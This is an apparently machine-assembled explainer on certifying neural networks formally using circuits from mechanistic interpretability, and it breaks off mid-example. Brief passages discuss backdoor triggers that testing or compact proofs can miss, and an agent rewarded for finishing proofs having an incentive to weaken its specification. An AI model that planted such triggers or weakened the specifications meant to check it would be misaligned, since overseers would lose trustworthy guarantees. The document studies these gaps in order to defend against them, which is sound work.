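# Circuit Models from Mechanistic Interpretability as a Basis for Formally Certifying Neural Networks

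## What circuits, certificates and network verification are

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm that a trained neural network's weights carry out. Formal verification is the older practice of proving, with machine-checkable mathematics, that a chip or program meets its requirements. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed combining the two by extracting a network's algorithm, writing it down exactly, and proving things about it that nobody can prove about the raw network. As of December 2026, it is still unclear how far this works and for which networks. The question matters most for systems that change their own weights, because each change produces a new network for which the old evidence may no longer hold.

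### Networks and circuits

A neural network is a calculation made of many simple steps. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, which pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by coefficients called weights, adds the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The units' outputs, called activations, vary with the input.

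The nonlinear function in most of the verification literature is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU is active when it passes its input through and inactive when it outputs zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula, and proving its properties would be easy.

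Transformers, the design behind current language models, also contain attention heads. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each. At a given position, an attention head scores the tokens available to it, converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and sums information from the tokens in those proportions. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) follows a common convention of dividing a head into a QK circuit, which determines how much attention each token receives, and an OV circuit, which determines what the head passes on from the tokens it attends to.

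A circuit in general is a part of a network, or a simpler model of that part, that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as a subgraph of the network's computation graph, whose nodes may be single neurons, attention heads or image filters, depending on how finely the researcher wants to cut. A very small network is enough to show the idea. It has one input x, between −1 and 1, three hidden units and one output:

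a = ReLU(x)
b = ReLU(−x)
c = ReLU(0.5x + 0.5)
y = a + b + 0.2c

When x is positive, a equals x and b is zero. When x is negative, a is zero and b equals −x. In both cases a + b equals |x|, so a and b form a circuit that computes the absolute value of x. The unit c is the remainder, meaning everything in the network that the circuit does not describe. A researcher can test this claim by patching, which means replacing the activations of chosen components with other values to see what the rest computes. With c patched to zero, the output is exactly |x|, which differs from the original output by at most 0.2. Trained networks are seldom organized this clearly, and finding the circuit is usually most of the work.

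### Tests and certificates

Testing shows how a network behaves only on the inputs tried. Extending the results to other inputs requires an assumption, usually that future conditions will resemble those of the test. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same conditions. If human drivers grow used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate no longer holds. The paper also cites ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release, but whose safeguards users found ways around within a day. Its third example is a hidden trigger, which an attacker can plant in a model so that finding it without the key is cryptographically hard. Even extensive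 ordinary testing is then unlikely to find it.

A certificate is a proof that a particular network meets a specification, and the proof can be checked by a procedure. The specification states exactly what property the network must have and for which inputs. For the little network above, it might be that the output y is at most 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. A certificate would prove this for all values of x in that range, including those no tester would think of.

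A proof could also come from any source, even an AI system that nobody trusts, as long as people trust the program that checks it. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that finding a proof can mean searching through exponentially many candidates, while checking one is quick. The proof checker for Metamath, a formal system that can express nearly all of mathematics, is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

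A certificate covers only what its specification describes. If the specified region leaves out inputs that matter, or if the formal definition of harm is poor, the network can be dangerous even though the proof is valid. Within that limit, a certificate gives much stronger assurance than testing. Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of assurance on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and automated attacks in the middle. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes a proof that failure is impossible.

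### How a verifier works

Programs called verifiers can already prove properties of neural networks, and they were developed independently of interpretability. A verifier takes a network, a condition on the inputs and a description of a bad output. It then either finds an input that meets the condition and produces the bad output, or proves that no such input exists.

The basic technique, bound propagation, starts from the range of the inputs and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each activation. In the example, x runs from −1 to 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1. The quantity 0.5x + 0.5 also runs from 0 to 1, and so does c. Adding up the smallest values, and separately the largest, gives an output between 0 and 2.2. This range is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5, because it allows a and b to both equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at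 once.

Branch-and-bound repairs this by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. If x is at least 0, then b is 0, a lies between 0 and 1, and c between 0.5 and 1, so y lies between 0.1 and 1.2. If x is at most 0, then a is 0, b lies between 0 and 1, and c between 0 and 0.5, so y lies between 0 and 1.1. In both cases y is at most 1.2, and the property holds. (The true range is 0.1 to 1.2, so the lower end is still a little loose. Further splitting would tighten it.)

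Modern verifiers need fewer splits because they carry sloping lines through the network instead of plain ranges. On this interval, a never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and b never exceeds (1 − x)/2. The two x terms cancel, so a + b is at most 1, and y is at most 1.2 with no case split. This works because the lines, unlike the ranges, preserve how a and b both depend on x. In larger networks the bounds from the lines also become loose, and the verifier has to split again.

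### Complexity and present scale

Verification by case splitting can be slow because each ReLU can be active or inactive, so a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) attributes the failure of early methods on large networks to general-purpose solvers, which may end up going through every combination. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so they expected any exact algorithm, including their own, to perform poorly in the worst case.

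Their algorithm still did well in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities, by letting a ReLU temporarily hold inconsistent values while the search repairs violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repair fails. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) later fitted Reluplex into the branch-and-bound scheme. Katz and colleagues tested the algorithm on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of cases. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues proved, among other things, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is far enough away.

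Verifiers have since become much faster. Some of the ACAS Xu problems originally took days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, held in July 2026, where three tools solved all 186 of these problems within the limit of about two minutes each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping-line bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors.

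| Networks in VNN-COMP 2026 | Parameters | Result of the overall winner |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 68 properties proved and 12 refuted, of 80 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 proved and 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 proved, of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 proved, of 18 |

The last two rows show that a network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only one pixel vary, while the transformer problems let every pixel change by one brightness step in 255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, had also removed the images that simpler methods could settle. Attention adds nonlinear operations that, unlike a ReLU, do not split into two linear pieces. To keep verification feasible, the transformers' designers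 limited them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component.

In the transformer row, a tool called ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while the winner proved 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but it returned ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the contest, and this benchmark has almost no cases with known counterexamples that could expose an error. Nobody can check ACT's results by inspecting its proofs, because the rules do not yet require tools to supply any. Ladner and colleagues list machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. Even the winner had one answer marked wrong, and the fourth-placed tool had 94. Much of what verifiers produce today is only the answer of a complicated program, so it does not meet the strict definition of a certificate given above.

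### Why most of these proofs are local

Most of the properties in the contest are local robustness properties. The verifier takes one input, such as a photograph that the network classifies correctly, and proves that the label stays the same under every small change up to a fixed size.

One is computational. Near a single input, most ReLUs are either always active or always inactive, so few need splitting and the bounds remain tight. As the region grows, more ReLUs can be in either state, and errors in the bounds on early layers grow in later layers. Whole-domain proofs do exist for small networks with few inputs. One benchmark in the 2026 contest asks whether a safety condition holds everywhere in the state space of a control system, and the winner settled all twelve cases. Those networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

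The other reason is that there is nothing else to specify. Nobody has a formula for "this picture contains a cat", so nobody can specify that a classifier is right about cats in general. Local robustness needs no such formula, because it only requires the classifier to give nearby inputs the same answer as a point where the answer is known.

Many local proofs do not add up to a global one. The contest includes image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. One of them labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, and for 66.0% of the test images α,β-CROWN could prove that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 never alters the correct label. This took a separate attempt for each of the 10,000 images, and together the boxes around those images fill less than one part in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the space of possible inputs. Most of that space is meaningless static, so the figure overstates the gap,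 but a new photograph will still almost certainly fall outside every box.

The same pattern holds for language. The closest the contest comes to verifying a chatbot is verifying two networks of about 4,000 parameters that classify sentences, for instance to detect when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers. The proofs cover boxes around those numbers for known sentences and their paraphrases, but not the language model itself.

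### What a circuit could add

A verifier of this sort treats the weights as an arbitrary table of numbers. A circuit explains why those weights produce the outputs they do, and a proof can use that explanation to avoid checking every case. Suppose a network consists of 150 copies of the pair a and b, each with its own input, and adds up their outputs. It has 300 ReLUs, as many as an ACAS Xu network, and a method that splits on every unit could have to check as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations. A proof that first shows that the pair computes an absolute value needs two cases, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0, and can then apply the result 150 times.

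The sloping lines would also be enough to verify this toy network, because it is so regular. Circuit-based certification depends on trained networks containing regularities that general-purpose bounds miss and that a researcher or an automated tool can find. It would help most with global properties, where case-splitting is infeasible. Gross and colleagues tried this approach on a small transformer and obtained proofs far shorter than brute-force ones, but with weaker guarantees.

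The bet could fail if an explanation of one network doesn't carry over to another, since networks trained by the same procedure can end up with quite different weights. It could also fail if some of what a network does has no description much shorter than the weights themselves.

### The original proposals

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, intended to certify code extracted from neural networks rather than the networks themselves. They expected that the powerful systems people eventually deploy would generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models seemed to them "far too messy to lend themselves to easy formal verification". On their account, a network is useful during training because small adjustments to its weights show how to improve it. Once it has found a good algorithm, ordinary software can run the same algorithm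 just as well. AI-driven interpretability tools would therefore convert what the network had learned into code, with a proof that the code met its specification. They expected no loss of performance and thought the whole scheme would soon be feasible.

The following year, Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and one of the creators of Reluplex, placed the idea in a wider framework. Under this framework, a guaranteed safe system needs a mathematical model of the world it acts on, a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier that produces the guarantee. Interpretability has a small role in the framework. They mention converting learned algorithms into verifiable code as a complementary approach, and say elsewhere that understanding a model's internals might strengthen the bounds that testing can give.

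Part of Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast has held up. They expected AI to speed up verification, and over two months, two people had an AI coding assistant write Vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 contest. Its score on the main track was within 3% of the winner's. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still listed the conversion of large networks into verified code as a research topic, and expected it to work for only part of what a system knows. It gave the example of a physicist who can write a program for a rocket-steering method they discovered, but not for the image processing they use to recognise their mother.

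The remaining option, which Gross and colleagues took, is to keep the network and use the circuit only inside the proof. Researchers then don't have to rebuild every ability in code, but the proof must show that the circuit and the network agree, which the original plan did not require.

The agreement holds for one particular set of weights, so it may no longer hold after self-modification, in which a system changes its own weights or code. Some procedure has to accept or reject each proposed change. For some changes it may be able to require a proof that the new network still meets the specification, and for the rest it has to rely on test results. The certification frontier is the boundary between these two groups of changes.

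### The parts of a circuit-based certificate

A certificate that rests on a circuit has four parts, and the three-unit network is large enough to show them all.

1. The specification gives the property and the inputs it covers. Here it is that y is at most 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1.

2. The circuit is a function simple enough to reason about directly. Here it is g(x) = |x|, which is at most 1 on that range.

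3. The correspondence bound is a proved limit on how far the network's outputs can differ from those of the circuit. If f is the network and Z the set of inputs covered, it is a number δ such that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x in Z. Hadad and colleagues use a condition of this form. Here the only difference is the term 0.2c, and c never leaves the range from 0 to 1, so δ = 0.2.

4. The checked proof puts the pieces together in a form that a trusted program can follow line by line. The circuit gives at most 1, the network exceeds the circuit by at most 0.2, and 1.2 is below 1.5.

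Whether the fourth part succeeds depends on the third. If a cruder argument had given a δ of 0.6, the sum would have been 1.6 and the certificate would have failed, even though the network's output never exceeds 1.2.

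## Choosing what to prove and what will check it

The specification for the three-unit network, that y is at most 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1, fits on one line. For a network that does useful work, people have to define good behaviour mathematically before a proof can start, and choose the program that will check the proof. Even a perfect circuit cannot correct a mistake in either choice.

### Four kinds of property

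Let f be the network, X the set of inputs it can receive, D a probability distribution over X, and B a set of bad outputs. Most properties researchers try to prove take one of four forms.

| Property | Formal statement | What someone has to define |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Pr(f(x) = t(x)) ≥ p, for x drawn from D | D and the right answer t(x) |
| Agreement on a region | f(x) and g(x) differ by at most δ, for every x in Z | the region Z and the simpler model g |
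| Ceiling on a rare bad output | Pr(f(x) ∈ B) ≤ η, for x drawn from D | D and B |
| Total absence of an output | f(x) ∉ B, for every x in X | X and B |

Average accuracy and the ceiling both depend on D, so a network can meet them and still fail on inputs that D makes rare. Agreement and total absence hold for every input in the set, so they still apply when an attacker chooses the input. If X holds N equally likely inputs, a single bad one has probability 1/N, so any ceiling below 1/N guarantees total absence. Testing falls far short of such low ceilings. A tester who sees no failure in n random trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so a ceiling of one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. A mechanistic estimate needs no trials, but it gives a best guess of the failure rate, not a ceiling.

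The claim of total absence, that a language model cannot produce a given text, is false under ordinary random sampling. The model's last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities and never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so every text is possible. A usable claim would concern the model's top-ranked token, or would require the probability of B to stay below some threshold on each input.

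One proof strategy can serve several of these forms. Jason Gross, the lead author of the compact-proofs paper, described it in AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a podcast interview from March 2025. The prover splits the inputs into cases C₁ to Cₘ, proves a worst-case bound bᵢ for each case, and adds the bounds up according to how often each case occurs:

accuracy ≥ P(C₁)b₁ + P(C₂)b₂ + … + P(Cₘ)bₘ

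In the simplest version, bᵢ is 1 if the proof shows that the network is right on every input in the case, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three cases make up 70%, 29% and 1% of the inputs, and the proof succeeds on the two large ones. Average accuracy is then at least 99%. If people worry most about the small case, they can reweight it to count for half the total, and the same proof gives a bound of 50%. If the specification is that no failing input exists, it remains unproven until the proof also covers the last 1%. Changing the property is easy, as AXRP's guest put it, but the bounds may get much worse.

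### Why "harmless" is not on the list

A property can be proved only if each of its parts has an exact definition. For a network that finds the largest of four numbers, t(x) is a formula. For a collision-avoidance system, X is a box of distances, angles and speeds, and B is a set of wrong advisories. Some properties of language models can also be defined exactly, such as the average error in predicting the next token of a fixed collection of text. Another is that a model, run without random sampling, never outputs a particular password, since a few lines of code can check whether a text contains it.

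No such code exists for "harmless". A sentence about which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed can help one reader avoid an accident and help another hurt someone, so B would need information about the reader and what happens next. Nobody can write down D either, because it would be the distribution of everything people will type next year. A developer could train a second network to label texts as harmful and define B as whatever that network flags. This specification is exact, but it counts any harmful text the second network misses as safe, and the proof has to deal with both networks.

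Defining harm by its physical effects is no easier. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could derive the consequences of an action, and even with such rules, the prover would need accurate data on the starting conditions. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* gives the example of biological safety, where a formal specification would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" because biologists do not yet know what a large share of human RNA does.

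This objection is right about specifications that refer to the world, and it is a serious problem for the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, which needs a mathematical model of the world a system acts on. It is much weaker against the four forms in the table. Whether f(x) lies in B is a question of arithmetic and doesn't depend on any fact about RNA. But properties of this sort are mostly proxies for what people care about. A model could be proven to predict text with excellent accuracy and still help someone build a weapon.

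### Can a proof of a weak proxy be enough?

Gross argues that anyone who finds a very compact proof of even a dull property should learn the mechanisms that matter for safety in the process. A long proof can consist of running the network on every input and adding up the results, which takes no understanding of the network. A short proof has to exploit the way the network works, which is why Gross calls finding proofs of reasonable size "understanding-complete".

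The sum over cases supports part of this. Within a case that the proof covers, the network is right on every input, so no hidden trigger of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe can make it fail there. If a case does contain a trigger, the proof of that case fails unless someone finds the trigger and excludes it. But a prover can also give up on a case, and giving up on a rare one barely lowers the accuracy bound. If the trigger is a string of odd characters, and odd characters occur in one input in a million, the prover can give up on all such inputs, lower the accuracy bound by a millionth, and keep the proof as short as before. That proof would be valid and compact without revealing the trigger.

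So the argument works for mechanisms that a network uses often. For rarely used mechanisms, it matters which inputs the proof does not cover, because even if their total weight under D is low, an attacker may be able to choose one of them. Reweighting D could make such a case count for more, but only if someone already suspects it.

The proxy is easier to defend as a target for automated interpretability. Gross mentions OpenAI's early work in which one language model labelled the neurons of another, and points out that it is hard to tell whether the labels are right. If an automated system has to deliver a proof instead, anyone can grade its understanding by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound, and the system cannot get a good grade by sounding plausible. For this purpose, the property need not matter for safety. Gross says the research began as an attempt to get proofs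 and became a way of grading explanations because proofs about large models are so hard to get.

### Proof assistants and the trusted base

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are proof assistants. A user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. As with Metamath, the proof can come from an untrusted source. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, points out that Lean has several independent kernels, which can check one another's results. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) called proof scripts one of the best applications of language models, because the kernel rejects a hallucinated proof and the model tries again.

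The trusted base is everything that has to be right for the conclusion to hold but that nothing else checks. The kernel belongs to it, and so do several things outside the kernel's reach. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three for Lean:

- A file can declare extra axioms, and so assume what it ought to prove.
- It can take shortcuts, such as a placeholder that lets an unproved lemma through, or a command that hands part of the checking to the compiler.
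- The formal statement may not mean what its title claims, and only a person can judge that.

A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from August 2026 is an example of careful checking. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote it in 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic reports that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a comparison tool confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Anthropic also had external checkers go over the proof. But Fermat's theorem is one line long and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries, whereas there is no reference specification for a chatbot to compare against.

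*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) shows how a formal statement can be wrong without anyone noticing. A benchmark included the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). An AI translator put the claim into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The same can happen with a network if someone defines the region Z so badly that it contains no inputs, because every network is robust on an empty region. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that got 89.5% of its graduate-level mathematical statements to compile, though only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

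They warn of a second gap, between a program and its formal model. When a language model translates source code into a Lean model, it may omit an error path, and the proof will still succeed. This gap is easier to avoid for neural networks than for most software, because a network is a fixed formula with a table of weights, and an ordinary script can copy both into a proof assistant without interpreting anything. However, the copied formula usually assumes real-number arithmetic, which no chip performs.

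### Real numbers and floating-point hardware

Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, numbers have eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 comes out as 256. The result can therefore depend on the order of addition. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two ones first gives 258. Two chips that add in different orders can return different outputs from the same weights and input.

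Numerical analysts have a standard bound for this. If a unit adds up n products of weights and activations, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most

γ × (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|), where γ = nu/(1 − nu)

and u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, provided that nu is below 1. In 32-bit arithmetic u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so with 4,096 products γ is about 0.00024. In pure bfloat16 u is 1/256, and with 256 products or more the formula gives no bound at all, which is one reason why hardware usually keeps the running total in a longer format. Errors from one layer pass into the next and can grow on the way.

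A certificate can account for rounding in two ways. The prover can bound the total rounding error and add it to the correspondence bound. This works for the three-unit network because the proof bounds y by 1.2, the limit is 1.5, and the error from 32-bit rounding is far smaller than the difference of 0.3. It would fail if the specification required y to be at most 1.2, since adding any rounding error would push the bound over the limit. Alternatively, the prover can define f as the exact sequence of floating-point operations. The theorem then applies to the hardware, but only for that order of operations, which may change with the chip or with how many requests the chip handles at once. Whether f is defined in real or floating-point arithmetic can also determine whether a property is true. With 32-bit numbers, a token whose score trails the best one by more than about 104 gets a softmax probability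 of exactly zero, while in real arithmetic the probability is always positive.

Rounding affects the checking too. Gross describes a certificate in two pieces: a function that takes any set of weights and returns a bound, and a theorem that the bound is valid whatever the weights are. The theorem needs proving only once, and after that, checking a network means running the function. Gross's group wrote the function in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and proved the theorem on paper, though both could go into a proof assistant. PyTorch rounds numbers, so a theorem about real numbers applies to the bound it computes only if someone accounts for the rounding.

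### Proving the code instead of the network

Gross also suggests proving things about the code an AI writes instead of about the AI itself, because that is easier. If the proof covers the program, users don't need to trust the AI that wrote it. Programmers build software from functions and loops that each have a purpose, processor manuals define what every instruction does, and the AI can repair the code if a proof fails because the code is wrong.

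The best evidence for this is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), whose authors include Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, the first two names on the compact-proofs paper. Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test enters a library at a particular point, so the team could derive its specifications from the tests with little extra work. A fuzz test checks individual inputs for crashes, and the specification extends that check to all inputs. The program must exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash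 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

According to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq. In the process, it found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat. The proofs cover compiled machine code for RISC-V processors rather than source code, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. The security firm Zellic works on binaries for the same reason, but for the more common x86 processors. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) acknowledges that x86 is notably harder to model.

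The guarantee has considerable limits, since it covers 239 entry points and not everything the libraries can do. It also does not carry over to the binaries people use, because most servers and phones run other processors. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) objects that the trusted base is still huge, because it contains a model of the processor and a model of how Linux runs a process, and wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without naming the properties. Not crashing is also a modest property, since a compression library that always returned an empty file would pass unless the fuzz test happened to check the result. OpenNET reports that the project went further in one case, where Claude proved the Linux kernel's zlib code correct against the published description of its data format.

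Three weeks later, Google DeepMind took on a richer specification. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved secrecy and authentication properties of the compiled code behind the messaging app Signal. A human guides one agent in writing the specification, other agents search for proofs on their own, and a proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. The proof does not cover group chats, the phone apps, side-channel attacks or key generation (*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*).

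Gross is right, then, that code is the easier target. Nobody has proved anything comparable about the language models that wrote these proofs. But verifying outputs only helps when the output is something like code and a specification exists, which excludes advice, persuasion and most of what people ask of a chatbot. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it cannot replace work on AI safety, partly because systems limited to it could not compete with generally capable ones. A proof about a finished program also doesn't cover what the AI did on the computer while writing it. And when a system modifies itself, its output can be its own next set of weights, in which case verifying the output no longer avoids having to verify a network.

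### What cheap proof writing leaves expensive

Before language models could do this work, the standard example of how much labour it took was seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. In the Anthropic project, a typical binary had 18,000 instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. One line of C usually compiles to several instructions, and the seL4 proof establishes that the code does exactly what its specification requires, a much stronger property than not crashing. Finding proofs now takes far less labour, but the proofs have not become shorter.

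This hardly matters for software, since computers can check hundreds of millions of lines, but it can be decisive for networks. An AI that writes a billion cases a second would need about 10⁸¹ seconds to write a proof that goes through 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states. Easier search helps only if a shorter proof exists. It could then help a great deal, because looking for a shorter proof largely means looking for a better circuit. Gross has met no fundamental obstacle to scaling such proofs up, but has not shown that short ones exist for large models.

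Choosing the specification also requires more care when proof search takes little effort. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove. A system that proposes changes to itself should therefore not write or alter the specification those changes have to meet. DeepMind's procedure, in which provers work against a specification they cannot alter, is a reasonable model for checking such changes.

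### Tying a certificate to the weights that run

A certificate applies to one set of weights, but a user who queries a company's server cannot see which weights produce the answer. The company might have certified one model and be running another, a routing service might have substituted a cheaper one, or an attacker might have tampered with the output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) addresses this with zkSNARKs, which are short cryptographic proofs that someone carried out a computation correctly. Others can check these proofs without repeating the computation or seeing the private data in it. Combined with a certificate, the scheme would work as follows.

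1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights. Nobody can recover the weights from it or find other weights that fit it.

2. An evaluator with access to the weights checks the certificate, confirms that the weights match the commitment, and puts the commitment on the certificate.

3. With each response, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights produced it from the user's input.

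A user who checks that proof and trusts the evaluator knows that the certified network gave the answer. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that proof of which model version is running shows an auditor whether it is the version they evaluated. The scheme does not ensure that the weights are good. A zkSNARK also works with whole numbers, so if the certificate is about real numbers, someone has to bound the difference between the two calculations.

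The main obstacle is computational overhead. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that the best zero-knowledge methods are thousands of times slower than plain inference. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, reduces the overhead to between 70 and 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). (MoE, or mixture-of-experts, models use only part of their weights for each token.) With that overhead, a provider could prove one response in a hundred and slightly less than double its total computation, provided that it learns which responses to prove only after sending them. These spot checks would soon expose a provider that always ran the wrong model, but a single response from the wrong model would go undetected 99 times out of 100. Confidential computing, in which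 the chip attests to the software it is running, adds far less overhead but requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

The commitment would also be useful for a system that changes its own weights. If even one weight changed, the old commitment would no longer match, so the system could not use it to prove its next response, and the certificate would lapse until someone certified the new weights.

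## Turning a circuit into a mathematical claim about the network

Research papers often present a circuit as a diagram with captions such as "this head finds the subject of the sentence". Such captions can guide a researcher, but a proof needs an exact function and an exact statement of how that function relates to the network. Some of the formulations researchers use describe only the network's outputs, while others also describe the steps that produce them.

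| Form of the circuit | What someone has to write down | What it claims about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Subgraph | Which components to keep, and what values to give the rest | The kept components are enough to produce the behaviour |
| Causal abstraction | An algorithm, and a map from groups of neurons to its variables | Patching a group of neurons has the same effect as changing the matching variable |
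| Layer-by-layer axioms | A program with one step per block of the network, and translations in both directions | Each step matches its block and can stand in for it |
| Extracted program | Ordinary code | The code gives the same outputs |

Whatever its form, the circuit has to be simpler than the network it describes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's by at most η on the inputs of a task. By that definition, every circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself and a whole network is a perfect circuit for everything it does, so a small error is useful only if it comes with a large simplification.

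### A subgraph with the rest patched

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define a circuit S as any part of a network's computation graph that contains at least one path from the inputs to the outputs. They run that part as if it were a network of its own and compare its answers with those of the full network f:

circuit error = 1 − (share of test inputs on which S(x) = f(x))

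The definition also has to specify what happens to everything outside the circuit. In the three-unit network from the start, patching c to zero gave a correspondence bound of 0.2. Patching c to its average value of 0.5 instead makes the same two-unit circuit compute |x| + 0.1, which differs from the network's output by at most 0.1, half the earlier bound.

Researchers also use patching to find circuits, and the result depends on the direction of the patch. In noising, they run the model on a normal input and give one component the value it would have on a corrupted input. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted input and restore one component to its normal value. If an output needs two components, like a logical AND, noising either one breaks the output, so noising finds both. Denoising misses both, because restoring only one doesn't restore the output. If either component is enough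 on its own, like a logical OR, denoising finds both and noising misses both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites this as one of several reasons why a recovered circuit may not be the only one that fits.

The size of the components also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons in a transformer) with circuits made of single neurons. The coarse circuits stay much the same from one input to the next, but those for unrelated tasks overlap heavily because they contain largely the same MLP blocks. Single-neuron circuits differ between tasks, but also between inputs for the same task. Neither kind is ideal for a proof, because a coarse circuit keeps most of the network and so simplifies little, while a fine one may hold for only a few inputs.

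### Causal abstraction

A subgraph does not specify what its parts compute, so causal abstraction compares the network with an algorithm that has named variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) uses an alignment that assigns each variable a separate group of neurons and maps that group's activations to a value of the variable. The alignment leaves out neurons that don't correspond to any variable.

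The main test of an alignment is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base b and a source s:

1. Run the network on s and record the activations of the neurons assigned to a variable V.
2. Run the network on b, but set those neurons to the recorded values.
3. Run the algorithm on b, but set V to the value it has on s.
4. Compare the two outputs.

If N is the network, A the algorithm and H the group of neurons assigned to V, the condition is

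N(b, with H ← H(s)) = A(b, with V ← V(s)), for every b and s.

When b and s are the same input, the interventions change nothing, and the condition only requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs. With different inputs it is much stricter, as a small network from the same paper shows. It takes two positive numbers and returns the larger one:

p = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
q = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
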